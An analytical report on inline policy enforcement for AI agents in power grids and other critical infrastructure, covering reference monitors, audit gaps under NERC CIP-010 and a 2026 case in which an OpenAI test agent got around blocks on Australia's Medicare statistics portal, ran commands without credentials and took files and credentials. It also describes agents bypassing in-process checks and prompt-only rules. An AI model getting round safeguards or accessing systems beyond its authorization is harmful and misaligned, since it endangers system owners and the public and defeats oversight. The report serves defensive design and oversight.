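# Inline policy enforcement for AI agents in critical infrastructure, and what audits after the fact miss

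## What inline enforcement is and where it can sit

Inline enforcement means checking a proposed action against a rule before it takes effect, with the power to stop it. A card terminal that declines a payment over the limit works this way. In a retrospective audit, someone reviews the records after the actions have taken effect. The reviewer can find a breach and have it corrected, but it is too late to prevent it.

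Most compliance regimes for essential services check conduct afterwards. This works tolerably well while an operator's equipment and procedures change slowly, because an auditor can then infer a good deal about this year's conduct from last year's. The inference is weaker for AI agents. An operator can replace an agent's language model, rewrite its instructions or connect a new data source in an afternoon, after which the agent may no longer behave as it did when the auditor sampled it. One response is to check actions as the agent attempts them. How well this works depends on what such a check can guarantee, how fast the operator can change its rules, how much delay it adds, how many harmless actions it stops, and what still needs an auditor.

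### Agents, tool calls and operational technology

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. The model only produces text. That text can include a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given parameters. The function might read a file or open a circuit breaker. The software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, where it influences the next choice.

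*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the resulting chain of steps an execution path. The same agent with the same task may take different paths on different runs, and the paper reports paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. There is therefore no single behaviour that an engineer could verify before deployment and then rely on.

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long: electricity, water, hospitals, payments and telecommunications. The operator is the organization that runs such a system, and the people on shift are its control-room staff. Much of the work depends on operational technology, the computers and controllers that monitor and move physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and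 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, lists industrial control systems, building management systems and fire controls among its examples. A mistake in operational technology can have physical effects, such as opening a valve, while a mistake in an office network loses or leaks data.

### What agents do in essential services in late 2026

Machines in critical infrastructure have acted without human approval for decades. Relays trip lines, controllers adjust valves, and some newer controllers run small predictive models to balance loads. These systems differ from a language model that chooses the action. In December 2025, CISA and its partners mapped where each kind of model typically runs in an industrial site, from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically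 run in the business networks, perhaps on data exported from the lower levels. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

It helps to sort the uses by what an agent may access. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, describes each level of autonomy by the tools that let the agent read, the tools that let it write, and the gates it cannot bypass. It also separates the authority to propose a change from the authority to execute one.

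Advisory tools are the best documented. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) showed several in a public webcast in March. One of them, aLLarMa, lets control-room staff ask questions about grid alarms in plain English and returns a table, a network diagram and an explanation. This year's version adds basic suggested actions, but staff still do the switching.

Pilots and research prototypes go further, though mostly inside simulations. In EPRI's Raphson, an engineer states an objective and approves a scope of work. A group of agents then sets up batches of simulations, fixes simple modelling problems and writes the report. EPRI says experiments with software for protective relays (the devices that disconnect a faulty line) are under way. A bad relay setting from such a study would presumably still have to get past an engineer before it reached a relay.

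Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) built and tested prototype agents in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*. One agent diagnosed and tried to repair simulated grid contingencies, in which the loss of a line or generator pushes the rest of the network past its limits. It repaired 17 of 39 and cut the total number of violations by 52.3 per cent. Another scheduled electric car charging and matched the best possible schedule because it used an optimization program for the arithmetic. A language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much demand unmet. They judge that agent skills have "barely reached" engineering work that demands verified computation.

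Evidence on agents that can change a live system is thin. Bilal and colleagues, who searched the literature up to 28 August 2026, found comparatively strong evidence for reading and diagnosis, but much less complete evidence as systems approach configuration changes and closed-loop control, where the agent keeps submitting changes and checking the results. They studied networks and cloud services, where changes have long been automated, so power and water are unlikely to be further along. Official statements suggest more advanced use. When CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents on 1 May, it described them as increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments. That may well be true, but showing it would require a named operator, a named system and a list of what the system may switch. The guidance itself, as TechInformed reported it, tells organizations to begin with low-risk,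 non-sensitive tasks.

The US power industry is still working out how to judge whether AI systems are ready to deploy. EPRI has started an initiative called SAFERai.power to help with this. According to T&D World, it will produce a risk framework covering failure modes, autonomy levels and guardrails, templates for vendors and utilities to document a system's risks, and an open-source assessment toolkit. More than 25 organizations joined as founding members, including the grid operators PJM and MISO, large utilities such as Duke Energy and Exelon, and NERC, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid. The initiative focuses on the decision to deploy. An assessment at that point can show that an agent behaved well in tests, but it doesn't settle what happens when the agent proposes something unusual eight months later.

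### The path of one request

In a hypothetical case, a transmission line is running close to its limit, and control-room staff have told an agent to relieve it. The agent reads the line flows and issues a tool call to lower generator 4's output from 180 to 150 megawatts.

The call goes first to a policy enforcement point, which intercepts requests to the generator and either lets them through or blocks them. Only the enforcement point holds credentials for the control system, so the agent cannot bypass it. The enforcement point forwards the request to a policy decision point, which checks it against rules that the operator's engineers maintain in a rule store. Suppose the store holds two rules for this generator: output must stay between 120 and 200 megawatts, and it must change by no more than 20 megawatts in any ten minutes. A target of 150 satisfies the first rule, but a drop of 30 breaks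 the second. The decision point returns a refusal, and the enforcement point blocks the call and sends the agent an error message. A log records the request, the readings, the version of the rules and the decision for auditors to use later.

The agent may well try again by requesting 160 megawatts, a drop of 20, which is approved, and then 150 a minute later. Each request is within the limit, but together they breach it, so the decision point needs a record of earlier requests. Kaptein and colleagues include this history in their definition of a policy, a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes and the state of the organization. The output is the probability that the action breaks the policy. For a yes-or-no rule like the one for generator 4, that probability is always 0 or 1.

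Splitting enforcement from decision lets one decision point serve many enforcement points, and lets engineers change a rule without touching the machinery that applies it. It also creates two delays. Decision latency is the time that one check adds to one action. Update latency is the time from when engineers decide to change a rule until every enforcement point applies the new one. If engineers cut the limit to 15 megawatts at noon and one enforcement point is still using a cached answer at 12:10, that point is still applying the old limit, even if the rule store already contains the new one.

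The check can let through an action that breaks the limit it protects (an unsafe approval) or stop a permissible action (a false rejection). The operator must also decide in advance whether the check blocks the action (fail-closed) or lets it through (fail-open) when the decision point returns no decision.

### Four places for a check

The enforcement point in the example is at the tool call. An operator can also put a check closer to the model or to the machine.

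The control closest to the model is a filter that screens the text going in and coming out during inference, the stage at which a trained model produces its answers. This is the only place where a check can catch a malicious instruction hidden in a maintenance ticket before the model reads it, or compare a stated plan with what the staff asked for. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a filter can find a social security number in an outgoing email but cannot tell that the agent read confidential deal data three steps earlier. The filter also has no independent reading of generator 4, because it works only with text.

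A check at the tool call can use the function name, the parameters, an identity and, if the operator stores it, the history. It can compare 150 megawatts with a limit, which is hard to do reliably when the figure is in a paragraph of prose. The check is weaker when an action does not arrive as a tool call, or when the call is vague. An agent that is allowed to run code can write a script that sends emails directly, bypassing the email tool that the operator governs. A call to a function named "run script" gives the check a name and a block of code, but little indication of what the code will do.

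The operating system and the network can catch that script, because whatever the agent writes has to open files and make connections, and a kernel or firewall can refuse them. An operator can also rule out a whole category of action at this level. For example, CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the operational network to the AI system, so that the AI system never has standing access to that network. But a firewall that can't interpret the control protocol can't easily tell a permitted connection carrying a sensible setpoint from one carrying a ruinous setpoint.

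The last place enforcement can sit is the equipment's own controller. It receives every command, whatever its source, has its own sensors, and can hold the generator within its mechanical limits even if every upstream check has failed. But a drop to 150 megawatts may be safe for generator 4 and still overload a line forty kilometres away, and the controller has no information about the line, the agent or the reason for the request.

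An operator can put checks at several of these places at once, and an action then goes ahead only if every check allows it. This increases both protection and false rejections.

### Checks that bind and checks an agent can skip

Security engineers distinguish preventive controls, which stop a breach before it takes effect, from detective controls, which find it afterwards. Inline enforcement is preventive. Audits are detective, and so is even a live alarm that sounds two seconds after a breaker has opened.

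Checks also differ in whether they bind, which matters at least as much for agents. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to move a generator by more than 20 megawatts is preventive in intent and makes a breach less likely, but nothing stops the agent if the model ignores the instruction or an injected one overrides it. Checks that developers build into the agent's own code are somewhat better, but they run under the agent's authority, and an agent that can write code can in principle write code that bypasses them. Kaptein and colleagues classify these as self-regulation. Withholding a permission does bind, but bluntly, because an agent without access to generator 4 cannot change its output even when it should. The same distinction applies to detective controls. A log that the agent writes about itself is only as reliable as the agent, whereas a log that the enforcement point writes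 covers every request that passed through it.

The conditions for a binding check are more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer, and the danger was a user who could program the machine and turn its operating system against the others. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device with a list of what its user may reach. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

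- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked, including for the operating system's own programs.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it, "exhaustively if necessary".

The last requirement came from experience with the operating systems of the day, which were too large and complex for anyone to certify. Anderson hoped to gather everything that security depended on into one small part and verify that part. The requirements are demanding when applied to agents. A check is not "always invoked" if the agent has a second route to the generator. It is not "tamper-proof" if it runs inside the agent's own process or uses a rule store that the agent can edit. A short program that compares two numbers can meet the size requirement, but a second language model used as a checker hardly can, because nobody can test it exhaustively or tell from its parameters what it will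 approve. Such a checker can still be useful, but its guarantee is statistical.

Anderson also noted that the mechanism only confines programs and is not by itself a model of a secure system. It enforces the list as written, so if the list gives generator 4 a limit of 300 megawatts and the true limit is 200, even a flawless reference monitor will approve 280 megawatts.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

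Even a perfect monitor with a correct list cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved a limit on what can be enforced by mechanisms that watch the steps of a running system and halt it when it is about to break a rule. These mechanisms include firewalls, operating-system kernels and reference monitors. They have information only about the steps so far, not about what the system will do next or what it might have done instead.

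Write ok(r) for the monitor's verdict on a run r, where a run is a sequence of steps that may be finite or endless. Schneider showed that an enforceable rule has to meet three conditions:

1. The verdict on a run depends on that run alone. The system complies exactly when ok(r) holds for every run r that it can produce.
2. Nothing later repairs a breach. If ok(p) fails for a finite run p, it also fails for p followed by any continuation.
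3. Every breach shows at some finite point. If ok(r) fails, there is a step i such that ok already fails for the first i steps of r.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties: some specified bad thing never happens. (The term has nothing to do with physical safety.)

Schneider's first example of an enforceable rule is that a program must send no message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read, after which it halts the program at any attempt to send. Kaptein and colleagues worry about nearly the same data leak 26 years later, a database read followed by an external email. In principle, a monitor can enforce a rule about a sequence of actions as long as it keeps track of the sequence. The ten-minute limit on generator 4 is enforceable for the same reason.

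The hard part is often identifying every action a rule must cover. The rule about messages holds only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending one, and Schneider warned that some may be deep inside the system. Likewise, an agent might change a generator's output without calling the function that sets it, by changing a market schedule, opening a breaker or editing the file that holds the limit.

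Some rules cannot be enforced inline, whatever the vocabulary. One is that confidential data must not influence what an outsider can observe. Checking this requires knowing what the output would have been with different data. That depends on runs that never took place, so the rule fails the first condition. An operator can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no external email after any restricted read, but that rule will also stop emails that leak nothing. Many false rejections probably occur because people cannot enforce the rule they want and use a cruder one that covers it.

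The other kind of unenforceable policy requires the agent to act, and it matters more for infrastructure. Schneider's example is a shop that must deliver what a customer has paid for. A monitor can prevent the shop from doing anything else after the payment, but it cannot make the shop deliver, because at every finite moment delivery may still be on its way. Similarly, if a rule requires the agent to lower generator 4's output whenever the line overloads, halting the agent for being slow leaves the line overloaded. Adding a thirty-second deadline makes the rule a safety property, because a violation can be identified as soon as the deadline passes. The monitor still cannot enforce the rule, because it cannot stop the deadline from passing.

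Later theorists showed that a monitor that can insert its own actions, as well as block others, can enforce some rules that a halting monitor cannot. CISA and its partners recommend similar failsafes, which return a process to conventional automation or manual control. A component that lowers generator 4's output itself when the agent has done nothing for twenty-five seconds could meet the deadline. But it would also be controlling the plant, so somebody would have to verify it as a controller.

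## How US power-grid audits handle an AI system that changes

Electricity is a useful place to start because its security rules are concrete. North American operators must follow mandatory standards, keep evidence of compliance, and show it to auditors, whose findings can lead to fines. These audits have a fair chance of catching an AI system that changes between visits, if any audits can.

### How NERC enforces its standards

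In the United States, NERC gets its authority from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Federal law lets FERC certify an organization to write reliability standards, which bind operators once FERC approves them (FERC, 2026, Order No. 919). FERC certified NERC in 2006. NERC's security standards are called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and separate ones cover areas such as staff training, network perimeters and incident response.

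NERC shares enforcement with six Regional Entities, each responsible for part of the continent. All seven bodies use a yearly implementation plan as their operating plan, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six. Their most thorough tool is the compliance audit. Organizations that balance supply and demand or run the transmission network usually have one every three years. For others, the Regional Entity sets the schedule according to risk, and the gap can be longer.

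Between audits, a Regional Entity can run a spot check on selected requirements or ask for a self-certification, in which the operator states whether it has complied. An operator that finds its own breach can file a self-report, which usually counts in its favour when the Regional Entity decides on a penalty.

NERC's *CIP-010-5*, the newly revised standard on configuration changes, requires operators to keep evidence for three calendar years. If the last audit was more than three years ago, the auditor may ask for other evidence covering the whole period since then. Auditors work largely from lists of changes. They choose a range of dates and ask, for each change that departed from the recorded configuration, when it went live, how staff tested it and whether the security controls still worked afterwards.

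The size of a penalty depends partly on the requirement's risk factor and the breach's severity level. In CIP-010-5, the requirement to manage changes has a medium risk factor, and a process that lacks the required authorization is a more severe breach than one that omits a single testing step. *NERC CIP Regulatory Change Management for Utilities*, a guide from the software vendor Serviceaide, puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day. That is the figure in the original statute, and FERC has since raised it for inflation.

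### What CIP-010 requires and how the revision alters it

CIP-010 applies to systems that NERC classes as high or medium impact, based on how much harm their loss or misuse could do to the grid. An AI tool must first meet the definition quoted in the Federal Register (2013), which covers devices whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. FERC approved a revised wording in 2026. An agent that sends commands to a large generator would probably be in scope, but a tool that summarizes yesterday's alarms probably wouldn't, in which case CIP-010 wouldn't cover any changes its vendor made.

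The version in force, CIP-010-4, centers on a baseline, a written record of how each system is configured. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* lists its contents: the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. Staff must authorize any change to these items and update the record within 30 days.

In March 2026 FERC approved a replacement, CIP-010-5, along with ten other revised standards. The reason was virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several virtual computers. These can start, stop and move between servers automatically, so a list of what was installed on a particular server soon goes out of date. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) adds that the baseline had shifted attention to documenting past changes, although the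 purpose had always been to authorize changes that affect security. The drafters therefore removed the baseline, though operators may keep using one.

| | CIP-010-4, in force now | CIP-010-5, mandatory from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that staff must authorize | Any change to the baseline | Changes that alter how a technical security control behaves |
| Required record | The baseline, updated within 30 days | No fixed baseline; change records are one accepted form of evidence |
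| Testing before a change (high-impact systems) | If the change departs from the baseline | If the change alters a security control, except in defined emergencies |
| Search for unauthorized changes (high-impact systems) | Every 35 days, against the baseline | Every 35 days, covering network access, shared hardware, software and patches, malware protection, logging, authentication and accounts |

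The revised wording covers changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". At first sight this looks promising for AI, since behaviour is exactly what changes when a vendor replaces a model. But the behaviour in question belongs to the security controls, such as a firewall or a password policy. An agent that starts making worse decisions about generators has not altered any of them. (EU law, by contrast, attaches duties to substantial changes in a high-risk AI system itself.)

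For some AI software, CIP-010-5 may even require less than CIP-010-4. If an operator installs a new release of the program that connects its staff to an agent, CIP-010-4 treats that as a baseline change because the software version is on the list. CIP-010-5 gives software updates as an example of changes that *may* alter a security control, and leaves the operator to define which ones do.

The new standard also doesn't take effect until 1 July 2028, though operators may adopt it early, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). The implementation plan that FERC approved allows early adoption 6, 12 or 18 months after 26 May 2026, so the first opportunity is in late November 2026. Until then, auditors will apply CIP-010-4 to everyone.

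### A vendor replaces the model

Suppose instead that generator 4's operator has no inline check, and the limit of 20 megawatts in any ten minutes is only an instruction in the agent's prompt. The language model runs in the vendor's data centre. The operator's server holds only a small program that sends requests to the model and carries out the tool calls that come back.

One night the vendor replaces the model with a newer one under the same name, without announcing it. When the old model had to lower output by 30 megawatts, it made a first step of 20 and waited ten minutes before the second. The new model finishes tasks faster and sometimes sends the second step after one minute. The agent otherwise looks the same, with the same account, the same network connections and equally sensible explanations.

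The operating system, installed software, custom code, open ports and patches on the operator's server have not changed, so the baseline is still accurate and nobody has a reason to open a change request. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, published by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber in September 2026, describes this gap and two similar ones. A vendor can switch on a new feature in a product that the utility approved years ago, and an employee can connect an approved tool to a new data source. Ampyx Cyber sells advice on such problems, so it has an interest in finding them, but the text of the standard supports it on this point.

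Assuming that the server counts as a high-impact system, these are the points at which somebody could notice:

| Review | Time after the update | What the reviewer examines | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room alarms | Seconds to minutes | Power flows, voltage and frequency | Nothing, unless the fast step pushes a reading past an alarm limit |
| Search for unauthorized changes | Up to 35 days | The server's configuration | No change |
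| Vulnerability assessment | Up to 15 months | Weaknesses in security controls | Nothing about the model's decisions |
| Compliance audit | Up to three years or more | Change records and test evidence | No record of this change to examine |

The last row is the hardest for the audit regime to handle, because auditors sample from a list of changes and this change never reached the list. The agent's action log may show the breaches, but nobody doing a configuration audit has a particular reason to compare that log with a ramp limit. The audit is therefore the earliest date at which this regime might find the problem, and it could easily end without anyone finding it.

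The outcome is somewhat better if the model runs on the operator's own hardware, because somebody then has to install a new file to update it. CIP-010 requires staff to verify, where the supplier provides a method, that the software comes from the genuine source and that nobody has tampered with it. Staff would at least know that an update was happening, but they could still miss the changed behavior with generator 4, because an authentic file can contain a model that behaves differently.

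Operators might also disagree about whether a new model file counts as a relevant change. NERC considered a similar case, the updates that let antivirus software recognize new malware. Routine updates are out of scope because they do not change how the control works. A vendor could argue that new model parameters are likewise just new data for an unchanged program. The comparison is poor because a malware signature adds one entry to a list, while the parameters determine nearly everything the agent does. But an operator that accepted the argument could probably defend that choice in an audit.

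CIP-010-5 would apply more directly if the agent were a security control, such as one that decides which remote connections to allow. A new model would then change the control's behaviour, and staff would have to authorize the change and verify that it did no harm. But NERC accepts a record that authorizes a system to make changes automatically. One such record could presumably cover a series of updates, but somebody would still have to verify the results, so they would need to know when an update had arrived.

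### How far the standards lag behind practice

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations describes a burst of research and new products as the power system itself becomes more complex, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* says the CIP standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updated systems in mind. A vendor's article is weak evidence for such a strong claim, but NERC has since said something similar about its standards in general.

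NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) is based on a review of whether the standards still provide enough protection. NERC staff and the Regional Entities listed 34 security risks, surveyed the industry about them in July 2025, and kept 22 for full assessment. They concluded that the sector's operating environment had "changed faster than the standards' scope and cadence of revisions".

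Most of the evidence for this conclusion concerns scope and has little to do with AI. Most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the high- and medium-impact classes. *CIP Roadmap*, Georgoulis's account from the Texas Regional Entity, also highlights the growing dependence on low-impact systems, including some solar, wind and battery plants. This matters for agents because an operator with no high- or medium-impact systems is entirely exempt from CIP-010. An agent that dispatched a few dozen small battery sites could therefore change weekly, and CIP-010 would not require the operator to record the changes.

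In the roadmap, NERC observes that AI is one of the main areas in which grid companies are adopting cloud systems, and it recommends raising its project on third-party cloud services from medium to high priority. A vendor's silent update is largely a cloud problem, since the vendor controls the machine that runs the model. The 2026 revision does not address this problem. GE Vernova, an equipment manufacturer, asked FERC to address cloud deployment in Order No. 919, but FERC declined to consider the request because it was outside the scope of the proceeding.

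The history of CIP-010-5 suggests how long a new rule might take. NERC set up the drafting project to respond to a FERC order of January 2016, and gave the same team the question of virtualization. It filed the standards in July 2024. FERC approved them 20 months later, and they become mandatory in July 2028, more than twelve years after the order. Some of that time is useful, because operators comment on drafts and then have two years to install whatever the new requirements call for. A rushed standard for equipment that runs for decades could also do damage. But a vendor may replace a language model several times in one year, and a standard that listed the kinds of change that matter could hardly keep up if it took this long to revise.

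### Estimating the exposure

The cost of a late discovery depends on how often the agent acts, how often it goes wrong and how long the problem lasts:

N = r × p × L

Here N is the number of breaches before correction, r is the number of actions per day, p is the share of actions that break a rule, and L is the number of days from the change until somebody corrects it.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the quantities interact. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions a day and, after the silent update, 0.5 per cent of them break the ramp limit, which is one breach a day. Suppose also that audits are three years apart, that the update is equally likely to fall on any day between them, and that the next audit finds the problem and the operator corrects it at once. The problem then lasts a year and a half on average, or about 548 days, which gives about 548 breaches. If the update arrives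 the day after an audit, the total is nearly 1,100.

If an inline rule stops a share c of the breaches, the formula becomes N = r × p × L × (1 − c). With c at 95 per cent, about 27 breaches get through before the audit.

An auditor who checks a sample of the action log may still miss the problem. If 0.5 per cent of all actions are breaches, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains at least one is 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the auditor would have to check almost 600 actions. If the inline rule has already stopped most breaches, the sample has to be far larger, unless the auditor also reviews the requests that the rule refused. Operators should therefore keep a record of refused requests. A sudden rise in refusals may also be the first sign that the model has changed.

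The 95 per cent might also change with a new model, because an inline rule stops the breaches its writers anticipated and the new model may go wrong in different ways. It might stay within the ramp limit but start lowering the output of the wrong generator. Most of the 27 breaches that get through would then be of a kind that no rule covers, and to find them, someone has to review the agent's conduct without looking only for known problems. Once engineers know about a problem, they can write a new rule, but every enforcement point then has to receive it. If the rule controls network access, it is itself a security control, and CIP-010-5 would require staff to authorize the change. NERC set no deadline for that authorization so that staff can make the change first in an emergency and have it authorized afterwards.

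By the same formula, and counting only the number of breaches, frequent review does better than a fairly good inline rule backed only by an audit every three years. If an operator leaves out the inline rule but has an engineer review the action log every week, and each review catches the problem, the average wait falls to three and a half days. The expected number of breaches falls to three or four, well below 27. Using both the inline rule and weekly review brings the expected number below one.

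A simple count gives every breach equal weight, though. For a ramp limit that mainly protects a turbine from wear, three breaches are much better than 27, and finding them on Friday is almost as good as stopping them on Monday. For an action that could black out a city, even a weekly review is not enough, because the first breach could cause the blackout.

### Would the operator notice sooner?

Defenders of the present system can fairly reply that control rooms don't rely on audits to catch urgent problems. Staff watch power flows, voltage and frequency around the clock and operate to real-time limits. If the new model acted too quickly and overloaded a line, an alarm would sound within moments and staff would take control of the generator from the agent. For that kind of breach, L is a matter of minutes and the 548 figure is irrelevant.

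The reply is even stronger for AI that only gives advice, because staff can still reject a bad recommendation. Grid operators mostly describe their use of AI this way. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a source of forecasts and recommendations that help control-room staff make faster, better-informed decisions.

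Operators also monitor their own networks, and a newer standard, CIP-015-1, will require more of it. Public Utilities Fortnightly contrasts this standard with CIP-010-4: instead of recording how a system is configured, the operator establishes what its traffic normally looks like and investigates departures. This is closer to what is needed for an agent that changes, and would probably catch one that began connecting to an unfamiliar server. It would be much less likely to catch the change at generator 4, where the same program sends the same type of command to the same device, only nine minutes too early. NERC also warns that without a clear picture of which devices and traffic belong on a network, such monitoring tools can produce large numbers of ambiguous alerts, and analysts may miss the ones that matter.

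The reply does not address breaches that set off no alarm. Ramping too fast may wear out a turbine over many months. An agent might also read files it should not read, or gradually use up reserve capacity that the grid will need only on the coldest day of the year. Real-time limits protect the current state of the grid, which none of these actions necessarily disturbs. The estimate of 548 applies only to these breaches, and only if the operator never reviews the agent's actions itself. Many operators surely do some review, but CIP-010 does not require it, so its quality will vary between companies.

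FERC has already rejected a related argument about exceptions. CIP-010-5 and several other revised standards let an operator skip certain requirements when its equipment cannot meet them, without asking for approval first. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities, and a group of operators in the Midwest argued that audits, spot checks and similar tools would be enough to oversee these exceptions. FERC found that relying only on such tools would not necessarily reveal in good time how many exceptions operators were using or what they were doing instead. It therefore ordered NERC to set clear criteria, make operators report each exception, and send FERC an annual summary.

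That ruling does not cover AI, but the remedy would be easy to apply there. An operator's contract could require the vendor to report each model update, and the operator could log the update in its existing change process. It could then test the agent on a fixed set of cases, including a 30-megawatt reduction at generator 4, before letting the new model act. CIP-010-5 allows this because it sets a minimum and lets each operator define which changes affect its security controls. The weak point is relying on the vendor for notice. An operator that can't count on notice would have to run the tests on a schedule, and L could then be as long as the time between two runs.

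## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal and how late it was found

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Services Australia did not notice, and learned of the access from an email almost twelve weeks later. An operator that buys an agent can at least write a duty of notice into the contract, but Services Australia did not run this agent and had no such protection.

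### What the agent did

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which researchers use for aggregate figures. Australian officials said it is separate from the systems that handle individual claims and personal information, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions a user might ask, and expects them to answer from published statistics. In this case, the question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was for internal use only and did not have all the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, according to the company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

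Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which also blocked some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "found a way around those blocks" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI later told the agency that the model had got the server to run commands sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

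OpenAI's review also found activity at the Institute, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles at first described the contacts with these three as "entirely normal". That became harder to accept a few days later, when OpenAI said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible.

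Marles called the impact of the Medicare incident relatively minor, which seems fair on the published evidence. Keeping the statistics portal separate from the claims systems probably did much to limit the impact. That separation was a preventive control that still worked after the portal's own defences failed.

### From access to announcement

All dates in this table are in Australian eastern time.

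| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told by about this date | 92 |
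| 24 September | Albanese announces the incident | 97 |

Most reports date the access to 18 June, 84 days before the email. It happened before dawn on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so the true interval is closer to 83 days.

The agent's access to the Medicare portal went undetected for up to 54 days. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then searched its earlier training and evaluation runs for other affected organizations and found the Australian activity. Without the July attack, OpenAI might have found the Medicare access much later or not at all.

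OpenAI took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, and did so by writing to an address the agency keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, which was "not good enough", KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

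Australia caused some of the remaining delay. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox, and a weekend then added to the delay. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. The public learned of it when Albanese spoke to reporters in New York, at least 43 days after OpenAI did. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) covered his remarks on the morning of 24 September in Australia.

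OpenAI had no deadline for disclosing the incident. According to Fortune (2026), the company had already confirmed another incident, in which its agents hijacked a wiki, only after Reuters reported it. It argued then that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such events. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure. A reporting deadline could have cut the 29 days between discovery and disclosure to a few, but it would have done little to shorten the 54 days before OpenAI found the incident.

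### The records behind the reconstruction

OpenAI could reconstruct the incident because it had kept records of its agents' runs. Its review covered billions of them, according to Information Age. Kwon said the review would go back to November 2025 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites.

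The portal's operators seem to have contributed much less to finding the breach. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability only after OpenAI described it. Albanese said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

So the affected agency at first had to rely on OpenAI's interpretation of its own logs, and that interpretation changed. OpenAI's email of 10 September said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement at the end of the month said the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have meant different things by "credentials", or it may have examined the logs more closely after the email. Either way, an agency that believed the email would have had little reason to change its passwords.

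By August, the agent already had the files. The vulnerability was also still open to anyone else who found it, and for at least the last 29 of the 83 days, OpenAI knew about it but Services Australia did not. Delays in detection and notice both add to L, the number of days until somebody corrects the problem, in the exposure formula from the power-grid example. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said AI had cut the typical time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even if the true time is a hundred times longer than ten hours, 83 days is too long. OpenAI's records can't show whether another intruder got in, because they cover only OpenAI's own agents.

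Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off when one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. In the week before the hearing, this let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, much faster than the earlier 83 days. But the alarm is a detective control, and it did not prevent the hack.

### Checks that OpenAI could have run

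Only OpenAI and Services Australia were in a position to check the agent's requests inline.

OpenAI's surest option was to let the model search a stored copy of public websites instead of the live internet. A stored copy has no government server to break into. But it also lacks the interactive reporting tools that many statistics sites offer, so it would be less useful for training a model to find public data.

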